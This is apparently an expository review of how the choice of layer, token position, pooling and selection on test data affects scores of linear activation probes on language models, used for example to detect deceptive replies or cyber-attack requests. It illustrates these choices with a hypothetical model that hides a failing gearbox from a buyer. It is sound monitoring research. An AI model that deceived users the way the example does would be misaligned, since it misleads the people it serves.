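# How the choice of layer and token position affects probe results on language models

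## What a probe reads, and the choices behind one score

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns input text into output text. It detects a property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a statement is true or whether a reply is deceptive. Probes need very little extra compute to run, because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyber-attacks, and Google DeepMind drew on the results when it deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model.

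In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks without changing the networks. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

Papers usually report a probe's performance as one score per test set. That score depends on the property, the training data, and the layer and token position the researchers chose to probe.

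### From a conversation to 24,000 vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and averages 3.94 English characters per token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector.

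A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector on its own. The running total h is called the residual stream. The activation that most probes read is the value of h for one token at one layer. Before the first layer, h holds only the token's embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. After the last layer, the model converts h into a prediction of the next token. In models that generate text, attention doesn't use later tokens, so a token's vector can carry information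 about earlier tokens but not later ones.

Chat models add a template around the text. Markers show where each message begins and who is speaking, and an end-of-turn token, identical for every input, closes the message. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained one set of probes on short user prompts, where template tokens made up 53% of a training example.

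Suppose a system message tells the model to sell a used car and mentions that the gearbox is failing. The user asks whether the car has any mechanical problems, and the model replies, in 300 tokens (roughly 200 words), that the car runs perfectly. The 80-layer model has one activation vector per layer for each token, so the reply alone has 24,000 vectors, containing nearly 200 million numbers. The system message and the question have their own vectors as well. Some of the reply's vectors are poor places to look for deception. Those at its first token can contain information from the system message but not from the false claim, which comes later, whereas those at the end-of-turn token can contain information from the whole exchange, if earlier layers have moved it there.

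### How a probe turns a vector into a score

Most probes are linear. They compute

score = w·h + b

where h is an activation, w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h measures how far the activation lies along the direction w, and a higher score counts as stronger evidence of the property. If the scores track the labels well, the property is decodable from the activations at that place. As Barez and colleagues stress, this does not show that the model itself uses the information.

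Researchers fit w in two main ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then adjusts w and b to fit the labels by minimising the sum of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. Because w has thousands of entries and a training set may hold only a few hundred examples, researchers often add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples.

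Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree about the direction even on clean data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) attributes this to irrelevant features that lie at an oblique angle to the one of interest. For example, suppose true statements lie at (1 + u, u) and false ones at (−1 + u, u), where u is unrelated to truth, such as the topic, and ranges from −3 to 3. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction of truth, but scores along it depend more on u than on truth. Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), which cancels u and gives +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, but no longer points along the direction of truth. The paper also describes a correction that multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which accounts for this interference when the test data resemble the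 training data.

A probe needs a threshold to flag anything, and a threshold that suits one probe may be useless for another. Papers therefore often compare probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, a probe might give five deceptive replies scores of 2.9, 2.1, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3, and five honest replies scores of 1.7, 0.2, −0.5, −1.1 and −2.0. The deceptive replies at 2.9 and 2.1 each outscore all five honest replies, those at 1.4 and 0.6 each outscore four, and the one at −0.3 outscores three. The deceptive reply therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A tie would count as half a pair. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often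 than the reverse.

The constant b has no effect on AUROC because it moves every score by the same amount. AUROC is also a poor guide to how a probe behaves at any particular threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of the others.

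### The choices, in order

Five choices stand between the 24,000 vectors and one score for the reply about the car.

1. The point within the layer. The equations above offer two, after the attention step (h′) and after the MLP (h), and a researcher can also read the stream before or after layer normalisation. McKenzie and colleagues read it before. Some researchers probe the output of a single attention head and not the residual stream.
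2. The layer. Its relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers, allows rough comparison between models: layer 31 of 80 is at 39%. Even the counting varies. Meta gives its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 32 layers, while *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists it with 33, the number one gets by counting the embedding as a layer too.
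3. The token rule, which determines which tokens' activations the probe may use. For the car reply it might admit all 300 tokens, or all but the last five, or only the end-of-turn token. It might also reach back into the system message.
4. Pooling in training, the method that combines the admitted tokens into one vector or one score while the researcher fits the probe.
5. Pooling in testing, which need not be the same method.

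The layer, token rule and pooling make up the readout setting. Eighty layers, three token rules and four kinds of pooling give 960 possible settings.

In the pooling formulas, the token rule selects tokens 1 to T, and s(t) = w·h(t) + b is the score of token t. The last column applies each formula to a four-token reply with scores 0, 0, 4 and 0.

| Pooling | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(T) | 0 |
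| Mean | (1/T) Σ s(t) | 1 |
| Maximum | max s(t) | 4 |
| Attention | Σ a(t) (v·h(t)), where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ exp(q·h(u)) | between 0 and 4 |

Attention pooling has two learned vectors. The vector v scores each token, as w does, and q determines each token's weight a(t). The exponentials make these weights positive, and the weights sum to one. McKenzie and colleagues use a single pair of vectors. Kramár and colleagues use several pairs and first pass each activation through a small neural network, so their version is no longer linear at any stage. Other rules fall between the mean and the maximum. For example, McKenzie and colleagues tried averaging the scores over every run of 40 consecutive tokens and taking the highest average.

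With a linear probe, averaging the token vectors and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores, but the order matters when one takes the maximum instead. "Last token" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the last word of the reply or a template token after it. Bajwa and Poesio removed template tokens from the high-stakes data they took from McKenzie and colleagues, and note this as a departure from the earlier study. A last-token probe can therefore read a different kind of token in the two papers.

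Some probes pool token scores differently in training and testing. One of the baselines in Kramár and colleagues uses the mean in training. At test time, it computes a moving average, E(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 E(t−1), starting from zero, and takes the maximum of E. On the four token scores above, E runs 0, 0, 2, 1, so the reply's score is 2. Kramár and colleagues also propose probes that replace the attention weights with a hard maximum at test time, so that a short harmful passage in a long input can still determine the score.

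A change in one reply's score affects AUROC only if it changes the order of the replies. Suppose the reply with token scores 0, 0, 4 and 0 is deceptive, and an honest reply scores 1.5 on each of its four tokens. Mean pooling gives the deceptive reply 1 and the honest reply 1.5, so the honest reply ranks higher. With the same weights w and the same activations, maximum pooling gives them 4 and 1.5, which reverses the order.

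### How researchers settle a choice

Researchers often choose a layer or token because it is the one people usually read. Kramár and colleagues specify "a layer from the middle of the model" in their set-up, without giving its index or a reason for choosing it. A conventional setting may be a bad one, but it was not chosen for its score on the test data, unless the convention itself came from scores on the same data.

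A researcher can also justify the choice of layer and token position before training a probe. Marks and Tegmark did this with an experiment that involved no probe. They paired a prompt ending in a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, with a matching prompt that made the statement true by replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto". They ran the model repeatedly on the false version, each time swapping in one activation from the true version, and measured how far the swap moved the model's output from "false" towards "true". One group of influential activations was at the statement's final word and the punctuation after it. Marks and Tegmark then trained their probes on the punctuation token at the latest layer in that group, which was layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

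For deception, Bajwa and Poesio used only the opening words of the assistant's reply, 7 of the 56 tokens in the example they print. They excluded the system message because in their training data it explicitly calls the assistant honest or deceptive, and a probe applied to it could succeed by detecting that word.

Researchers can choose a layer and pooling rule by comparing scores on data separate from the test data used for the reported results. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They split the data into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and rotated until each part had served once as the test. Their plotted curve peaks at layer 30, but they used layer 31, which had scored highest in an earlier run of the same procedure. They chose attention pooling based on AUROC on development data, although another rule scored slightly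 higher on the test data. Selection data can be more or less separate from test data. In this study, four of the six evaluation datasets supplied both development and test examples, while the other two supplied only test examples.

The choices behind a score can still depend on one another when they are made on separate data. McKenzie and colleagues selected the layer with a mean-pooled probe, then compared several kinds of pooling at that layer, as did Bajwa and Poesio. If last-token pooling works best at a different layer, this comparison understates its performance. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge a related bias from selecting the layer with difference-of-means probes and then using it for logistic regression as well.

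The remaining way is to select on the test data. A researcher trains a probe at every setting in some range (a sweep), scores all of them on the test set, and reports the best score. Because that number is the highest of 80 or 960 scores, it is biased upward, an error known as selection bias. Plotting test scores by layer is harmless, but quoting the peak of the plot as the probe's performance introduces the bias.

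A single study can choose its layer by convention, its token rule by argument and its pooling by selection, so these labels apply to each choice rather than to the whole paper. When one paper reports an AUROC of 0.95 and another 0.90, the gap may come from the models, the data, the fitting method or the readout setting (the layer, token rule and pooling). Measuring how far the readout setting alone can move a score requires holding everything else fixed.

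## Why layer, token and selection should affect the score: theory

The readout setting can change a score in three ways, even when the model, the data and the fitting method stay fixed. First, activations differ in how much of the relevant information they hold and in whether a linear probe can use it. Second, pooling mixes tokens that show the property with tokens that don't. Third, choosing the best of many scores raises the reported number even if all the settings are equally good. Each effect follows from fairly simple mathematics, but how well that describes a real model depends on its assumptions.

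### Where a property can be read

No calculation on an activation h can add information about the text X it came from. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about which text will turn up, and the mutual information I(h; X) = H(X) − H(X | h) is how much knowing h reduces that uncertainty. If g depends on h alone, then I(g; X) ≤ I(h; X). This is the data-processing inequality, and it also holds when a label Y, such as "deceptive", takes the place of X.

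In a model that generates text, the vector at token t depends only on tokens 1 to t, so its information about the text has a ceiling:

I(h(t); X) ≤ H(x(1), …, x(t))

The ceiling never falls as t grows, because each new token adds H(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t)), which is never negative. In the failing-gearbox example, the ceiling is therefore higher at the end-of-turn token than at the reply's first token.

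The vector at a late token also has enough capacity to store the information in a whole reply. A reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 300 × 17 = 5,100 bits, while one vector of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, could store 131,072 bits. This capacity does not guarantee that the model has moved the information to that token.

Prottasha, Kowsher and colleagues (2026), in *Monkey Jump MoE-Style PEFT for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, a paper about cheap fine-tuning, try to close this gap with a theorem. It states that the last token's vector holds at least as much information about the input as any earlier vector, and at least as much as the mean of all the vectors. The proof needs two assumptions. One concerns the information a vector loses, ε(t) = H(x(1), …, x(t)) − I(h(t); X), and requires that

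ε(t+1) − ε(t) ≤ H(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t))

Substituting the definition of ε and cancelling terms turns the first assumption into I(h(t); X) ≤ I(h(t+1); X), which is the first half of the theorem. The second assumption is that the earlier vectors add no information once the last one is known, and the claim about the mean follows almost immediately. So the theorem is correct, but its assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. The first assumption fails before the first layer if the text ends in an end-of-turn token. That token's embedding is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the text, while the embedding of the word before it contains some.

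Prottasha and colleagues also tested the idea with linear probes. In one layer, probes on a late token reached 82–90% accuracy across several text-classification tasks, against 47–57% for the first token. The paper is inconsistent about the late token's position, describing it both as the closest to the end and as the 30th from the end. Pooling over tokens raised accuracy by another 1–3 points. This gain is consistent with the theorem, which concerns all the information in a vector, because a linear probe can use only some of that information.

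The same distinction explains why depth can help at all. Let V(ℓ) stand for the vectors of all tokens at layer ℓ. The model computes V(ℓ+1) from V(ℓ) and nothing else, so

I(V(ℓ+1); Y) ≤ I(V(ℓ); Y)

for any property Y of the text. Taken over all positions together, a deeper layer can never hold more information about the text than a shallower one. If the amount of information settled a probe's score, the best place to read would be the embeddings, before the model has done any work.

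Later layers can help a linear probe by combining information that earlier layers hold separately. For example, let f be +1 if the system message describes a sound car and −1 if it describes a faulty one, and let c be +1 if the reply claims that the car is sound and −1 if it admits a fault. The reply is deceptive when f and c differ. Suppose that one token's vector contains f and c as two of its numbers, and a linear probe computes w₁f + w₂c. The two deceptive cases score w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂), and the two honest cases score w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂). Both pairs are symmetric around zero, so if the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights, even though f and c together determine whether the reply is deceptive.

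Suppose the next MLP computes max(0, f − c) + max(0, c − f) and adds the result to the vector as a third number. This number equals 2 for the deceptive cases and 0 for the honest ones, so a linear probe that reads it has an AUROC of 1. The vector contains no more information than before, but the model has now computed the comparison, which a linear probe can't do.

The amount of information at a single position can also grow. The vector of token t at layer ℓ+1 depends on the layer-ℓ vectors of all tokens up to t, because attention brings them in, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to that position alone. In the extreme case of the end-of-turn token, a probe on the embedding gives every reply the same score, so all pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Any AUROC above 0.5 at a later layer must come from information in other tokens. Which layers are useful therefore depends on the token,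 and an early layer that is useless at the end-of-turn token may already work well at the words of the reply.

Probe scores can also fall in later layers. A layer adds to the residual stream, and what it adds can cancel something already there or make it harder to separate from other features. The final layers prepare a prediction of the next token, and a model can predict the next token well without keeping the truth of an earlier statement easy for a probe to read. This argument is consistent with a score that rises and then falls with depth, as people often expect, but equally with a plateau or a second peak. Only experiments that vary the layer can show at what relative depth a peak lies.

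*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) derives a stronger result from stronger assumptions. In its model, one block of computation runs repeatedly, and each run shrinks the distance to an ideal representation by a factor κ below 1. After L runs, the remaining error is at most κ^L times the initial error, plus a floor that depends on how well one block can approximate the ideal step. With κ = 0.8, the first part falls to 11% of its starting value after 10 runs and to about 1% after 20, so extra depth helps less and less. In a simulation with a 4,112-parameter block, the distance did shrink over repeated runs. The theory gives a reason to expect very early layers to be poor. It offers little guidance on where deception would be easiest to read, because ordinary language models have different weights in every layer and the theory's ideal representation is the best one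 for predicting tokens.

Wang divides a linear probe's excess risk, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier, into two parts. The first comes from the representation, since even the best linear probe may be unable to recover the property from it. The second comes from estimating the probe's weights from a limited number of labelled examples. This division makes sense at any layer. A layer can score badly because the property isn't linearly readable there, or because the training set was too small for the probe to find a direction that does exist. More training data helps only in the second case, so the best layer for a probe trained on 200 examples may not be the best for one trained on 20,000.

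The information argument also applies to a network with random weights, which passes information along and keeps some of it linearly readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes sentiment probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies. A score well above 0.5 therefore shows that a layer carries usable information about the label, but not whether training put it there.

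### What pooling does to a score

With fixed weights, the equivalence of averaging vectors and averaging scores takes one line:

w·[(1/T) Σ h(t)] + b = (1/T) Σ [w·h(t) + b]

The identity needs every step between the activation and the final number to be linear. Four common steps break it.

- Normalisation. Take w = (1, 0) and two token vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 3). If the researcher rescales each vector to length 1 before scoring, the scores are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Averaging first gives (0.5, 1.5), which after rescaling scores 0.32. Subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by fixed standard deviations is harmless, because the same linear map applies to every token.
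- Conversion to probabilities. Token scores of 0, 0, 4 and 0 have a mean of 1, which the logistic function turns into 0.73. Converting each score first and then averaging gives 0.62. A reply that scores 0.6 on every token gets 0.65 either way, so the two procedures rank these replies in opposite orders.
- The maximum. With w = (1, 1), the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) each score 2, and so does their maximum. Taking the largest value of each coordinate first gives (2, 2), which scores 4.
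- Separate fitting. A probe fitted to one average vector per reply and a probe fitted to every token, each labelled with its reply's label, generally have different weights. If all replies have the same length, the difference of means comes out identical. With unequal lengths, long replies count for more in the token-level version. Logistic regression differs even at equal length, because single tokens vary much more than averages do and most of them may carry the label without showing the property.

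Pooling has its largest effect when only a few tokens show the property. Suppose that the probe's score on every token is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent from token to token, and that in a deceptive reply five tokens score 3 higher on average. The five shifts add up to 15, so the mean over T tokens is higher by 15/T in a deceptive reply. The noise in that mean has a standard deviation of 1/√T. The difference in score between a deceptive and an honest reply is therefore normally distributed with mean 15/T and variance 2/T, and the AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

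AUROC = Φ[(15/T) / √(2/T)] = Φ(15/√(2T))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For 30 tokens this is Φ(1.94), or about 0.97. For 300 tokens it is Φ(0.61), or about 0.73. Nothing about the five tokens has changed. The other 295 simply add noise to the average.

Other ways of reading the same 300 tokens give very different results.

| Reading | 30 tokens | 300 tokens |
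|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Maximum of all tokens | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Last token, if it is one of the five | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Last token, if it isn't | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the five tokens alone | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Maximum pooling performs only slightly worse on longer replies, because the highest of 300 noise draws rarely exceeds the highest of five tokens centred on 3. But if the same total shift of 15 is spread evenly over 300 tokens, so that each rises by 0.05, the maximum drops to 0.54, while mean pooling still gives 0.73 because it depends only on the total. The mean is therefore better suited to a property that is spread across the whole reply, and the maximum to one that shows in a few words. Attention pooling can in principle learn either pattern, but it requires estimating a second weight vector from the training data.

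The last row of the table shows what a token rule could achieve if someone knew in advance which tokens matter. This is a reason to exclude template tokens or restrict a probe to the words of the false claim. The row also shows the risk of reading a single token, since the last token in this example gives either 0.98 or nothing. In a real model, attention can copy information from the five tokens to the last one, and whether it does depends on the layer.

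Assuming independence overstates how well mean pooling works. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, so their errors tend to be correlated, and averaging can't remove an error that all tokens share. If the noise of any two tokens has a correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is (1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T, which approaches ρ rather than zero as T grows. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the AUROC of mean pooling from 0.97 to 0.84 for 30 tokens and from 0.73 to 0.54 for 300.

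The calculation also assumes that the probe has found the right direction, and pooling in training makes that harder too. Suppose a researcher fits a difference of means to 200 deceptive and 200 honest replies, and the activations have independent unit noise in all 8,192 dimensions. For 30-token replies, the average vectors of the two classes differ by 0.5 along the true direction, but chance differences in the other dimensions add up to a length of about 1.65. For 300-token replies, the figures are 0.05 and 0.52. The fitted probe points mostly in irrelevant directions, and its AUROC on new replies is about 0.71 for the short ones and 0.52 for the long ones. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 8,192 directions, so this example overstates the effect. The error still belongs to the estimation part of Wang's division, which pooling can increase without changing what the tokens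 contain.

The size of these effects depends on how concentrated the property is, so experiments that vary the pooling are needed to measure it. The formula gives one fairly firm prediction, that for a property confined to a few tokens, the gap between mean and maximum pooling should widen as texts get longer.

### What choosing the best setting does to a score

A probe's score on a finite test set differs from its true score, the one it would get on unlimited data of the same kind. Chance raises the scores of some settings and lowers those of others, so the highest score in a sweep is more likely to be one that chance raised.

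To see by how much, suppose that k settings all have the same true score. Let s be the standard error of each measured score (a different quantity from the token scores above), and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two settings. The error of setting j then has the form

s·(√r·C + √(1 − r)·Z(j))

where C is luck that all settings share, for example an unusually easy test set, and Z(j) is luck peculiar to setting j. Both are standard normal and independent. Taking the maximum over settings leaves the shared part alone, and its average is zero. The peculiar part contributes its largest value. On average, therefore, the best score exceeds the truth by

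s·√(1 − r)·m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal numbers.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe's true accuracy is 0.80 at every layer. With 200 test items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, and m(32) is 2.07. If the errors are independent, the best layer will score about 0.80 + 0.028 × 2.07 = 0.86. If r = 0.9, the excess over 0.80 is multiplied by √0.1, and the best layer will score about 0.82. The next table extends the example to a few settings and to the 960 combinations of layer, token rule and pooling counted earlier.

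| Settings compared | m(k) | Best score, independent errors | Best score, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 960 | 3.23 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Increasing the number of settings from 32 to 960 raises m(k) by only about half. The correlation and the size of the test set matter more. A tenfold larger test set shrinks the excess exactly as much as a correlation of 0.9 does.

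Probes from one sweep should have strongly correlated errors, because they are tested on the same items and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. For accuracy, r is the correlation between two probes in which items they get right, which anyone with the item-by-item results can compute. Two probes that are each right on 80% of items have r = 0.9 if exactly one of them is right on 3.2% of items, or about 6 in 200. Probes from distant layers or different token rules will presumably disagree more often, so the realistic figure for a broad sweep lies between the last two columns. The formula is a simplification because it uses the same r for every pair.

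The same reasoning applies to AUROC. On a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative examples, a probe that performs at chance has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04. The best of 32 such probes, one per layer, would average about 0.58 if their errors were independent and about 0.53 if the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.9.

The excess is usually smaller when the true scores differ, because a clearly better setting can score highest without luck. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict chemical properties, points out that selection bias may be absent or negligible if only a few stable models are compared. When the true scores differ, however, it is possible to pick the wrong setting. With true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.84 and 200 test items, the worse of two layers scores higher about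 15% of the time if the errors are independent, and about 1% of the time if r = 0.8.

Statisticians have long known that the lowest error estimate among several settings tends to be too low. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) shows that if k settings have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high, the lowest estimate falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, or 97% for five settings. The formula implicitly assumes that the estimates are independent, and it gives the probability of an underestimate, not its size.

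They then measured the size of the bias in a simulation modelled on gene-expression studies. Each artificial dataset had 40 samples with 6,000 features and two classes that didn't differ at all, so no classifier could achieve an error below 50%. They tuned a classifier by cross-validation and recorded the cross-validated error of the best setting. Over at least 1,000 datasets, this error averaged 37.8% for one kind of classifier and 41.7% for another, while the error on 20,000 fresh samples averaged 50.0% for both. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the cross-validated estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

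Both biases, about 12 and 8 points, are larger than the 6 points in the table above for 32 settings with independent errors, mainly because there were only 40 samples. An error rate of 50% measured on 40 independent samples has a standard error of about 8 points. With that standard error, the formula gives a 12-point bias for very roughly ten independent settings and an 8-point bias for four or five. Varma and Simon searched over wide ranges of values, so most of the settings they tried must have made nearly the same mistakes. A layer sweep probably also has far fewer effectively independent settings than the number tried.

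Selection can also make the chosen classifier worse, as well as inflating its reported score. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) drew 1,000 training sets of 64 samples and, on each, adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell only at first and began to rise after about 30–40 steps, because further adjustment only fitted noise in the sample. They conclude that the effects of such over-fitting are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They tuned continuous parameters, which leave more room for over-fitting than a list of 32 layers does, so their experiment is better evidence that selection can cause over-fitting than of how large the effect is for probes.

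They also point out that the error of any selection criterion has two components, a systematic bias and a variance that depends on the sample. A bias that affects every setting equally doesn't change the ranking, but variance does. A large selection set from slightly different data can therefore be better for choosing a layer than a tiny one from exactly the right source, though the large set would be a poor basis for the reported score.

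Neuroscientists met the same problem when choosing which part of a brain scan to analyse, which is much like choosing a layer and token. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use the term "double dipping" for selecting what to analyse and then analysing it with the same data. They argue that this distorts the results whenever the reported statistic isn't independent of the selection. A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a British brain-research unit, compared two experimental conditions whose difference was zero by design. The difference looked significant (p < 0.01) in a region picked with the same data, but not in a region picked with independent data.

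*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same warning to language models. The paper takes a randomly initialised BERT, averages its activations over each of 300 film-review sentences, and correlates many components of every layer with the sentiment of the review. Some combinations of layer and component pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, as some will by chance when enough are tested. In a sweep of 960 settings with no signal, we would expect 48 to pass. The correlations are weak, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons should leave none of them significant.

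The paper also proposes a test that can take a whole sweep into account. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised versions of the model and computes

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the score in this formula is the best of the whole sweep for both the trained model and the random ones, then luck from selection affects both sides of the comparison. Twenty random versions are enough to reach p = 0.048. The comparison tests whether the trained model beats random ones, but it doesn't correct the score itself for selection.

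To get an unbiased score, one has to choose the layer and pooling method on some data and measure the score on other data. With plenty of labelled examples, a three-way split is enough. One can fit the probes on one part, choose the layer and pooling method on another, and score only the chosen probe on the third. With few examples, nested validation makes better use of the data.

1. Split the labelled examples into five parts and set one aside.
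2. On the other four, run an ordinary cross-validation of every setting and pick the best.
3. Refit a probe at that setting on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, and average the five scores.

The part set aside never influences the choice of setting, so its score isn't inflated by choosing a setting that did well by chance. With 960 settings, five outer splits and five inner splits, this takes 24,000 fits plus five refits. That is a lot for a large model but usually manageable for linear probes, since the researcher can store the activations once and reuse them.

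In their simulation, Varma and Simon found that nesting removed nearly all the optimism. The nested error estimate averaged 54.2% against a true 50.0% on the data without signal, and 35.3% against 32.0% on data with a real difference in ten of the features. Both estimates are pessimistic, which they attribute to fitting each classifier on 39 samples when the final one has 40. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* identifies nesting with a procedure that the statistician Mervyn Stone had described before their paper, and notes that researchers still often report the winning setting's own cross-validated error instead.

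The average from step 4 describes a procedure, not one particular probe. If the five rounds pick five different layers, the data don't support a claim that the property is best read at any one of them. Nested validation also protects only against bias from choices made inside the loop. Cawley and Talbot insist that researchers repeat the whole selection for every new sample. A researcher who drops a token rule after seeing it fail on the full dataset, then runs nested validation on the remaining rules, has already used the held-out parts to choose. And because all five parts come from one pool of examples, the estimate holds for data of the same kind. A setting chosen without selection bias on short, simple statements can still be wrong for long conversations.

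## Experiments that vary the layer

A layer sweep varies only the layer, which gives a curve of probe scores against depth. The location of the peak matters less if the curve is nearly flat, so a sweep is most informative when it also reports how much lower the scores are at other layers.

Around 2019, several studies of BERT found that linguistic features were easiest to read from its middle layers. Early work on hallucination detection often tested only a few layers, but the sweeps below cover every layer or every second one.

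### 617 curves, mostly from small encoders

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained a linear probe and a small neural network at each layer of 25 pretrained models, using 13 English datasets. The tasks were classifying a text (for example by sentiment or news topic), classifying a pair of texts (for example by whether one implies the other), rating how similar two sentences are, and answering multiple-choice questions. They reduced each text to one vector in up to four ways. Averaging over three random seeds gave 617 curves, each covering about 14 layers.

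Of these curves, 183 peak in the first third of the model, 140 in the middle third and 294 in the last third. The pattern differs by task. The last column of the table shows how far the last layer scores below the best one on average, in hundredths of accuracy (or of rank correlation, for sentence similarity).

| Task | Curves | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in last third | Last layer below best |
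|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 287 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 5.15 |
| Pair classification | 158 | 13% | 30% | 56% | 2.15 |
| Sentence similarity | 82 | 13% | 40% | 46% | 11.10 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33% | 34% | 32% | 1.16 |

Text classification curves often peak in early or late layers, but rarely in between. Much of this pattern comes from whether the probe uses the CLS token or mean pooling. BERT-style models put the special CLS token at the start of each text, and researchers often use its vector to represent the whole text. Curves for the CLS token peak in the last third of layers 67% of the time, while curves for mean pooling peak in the first third 61% of the time. These percentages overstate the contrast, because Batra and colleagues used plain mean pooling only for text classification. But even within text classification, some layer in the first third comes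 within one point of the best layer in 83% of the mean-pooled curves, compared with 21% of the CLS curves.

The reason is probably the same as for the end-of-turn token discussed earlier, since the CLS embedding is also the same for every text. But an average of word embeddings already reflects which words occur, which may be enough to recognise a news topic.

The depth at which probe performance peaks also varies with the kind of model. The median peak is at 17% of depth for encoder-decoders such as T5, 54% for decoders, 73% for encoders such as BERT, and 92% for encoders fine-tuned to represent whole sentences.

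Batra and colleagues based their main analysis of the last layer on 383 sweeps of 12 encoders. The last layer was the best in 23.5% of the sweeps and among the best three in 38.9%. On average, it scored 3.00 points below the best layer. This gap is somewhat too large because they used the same scores to choose the best layer and to measure the gap. If a 12-layer model had a true accuracy of 80% at every layer, the test set had 2,000 items, and the layers' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the formula for selection bias would give the best layer a lead of about half a point through luck alone. Most of the 3 points is therefore probably real, although small test sets would produce a larger bias.

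These results are weak evidence about chat models. The models in the main study have between 66 million and 581 million parameters, and most are encoders, in which every token can receive information from the whole text. Only 48 curves come from decoders, which generate text from left to right, and all 48 are for multiple-choice questions. The middle half of their peaks lie between 33% and 69% of the model's depth, and the last layer scores on average 1.6 points below the best one.

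Half of these 48 curves may be uninformative, because they come from probes on what the paper calls the CLS token, which it defines only for BERT-style encoders. If this means the first token, its vector in a decoder can't contain anything about the question that follows. The curves would then be flat because there is no signal at any layer. That would explain why a layer in the first third scores within one point of the best layer in all 24 of them, compared with 54% of the decoders' last-token curves. In a small follow-up on Qwen3.5-4B, a decoder with 4 billion parameters, the last layer scored 3.8 points below the best, averaged over six sweeps.

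### Hallucination detection

Sweeps for hallucination detection use larger models that generate text. The probe is trained to separate correct answers from hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the last token's activations at each layer. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but which one varied considerably between datasets and models.

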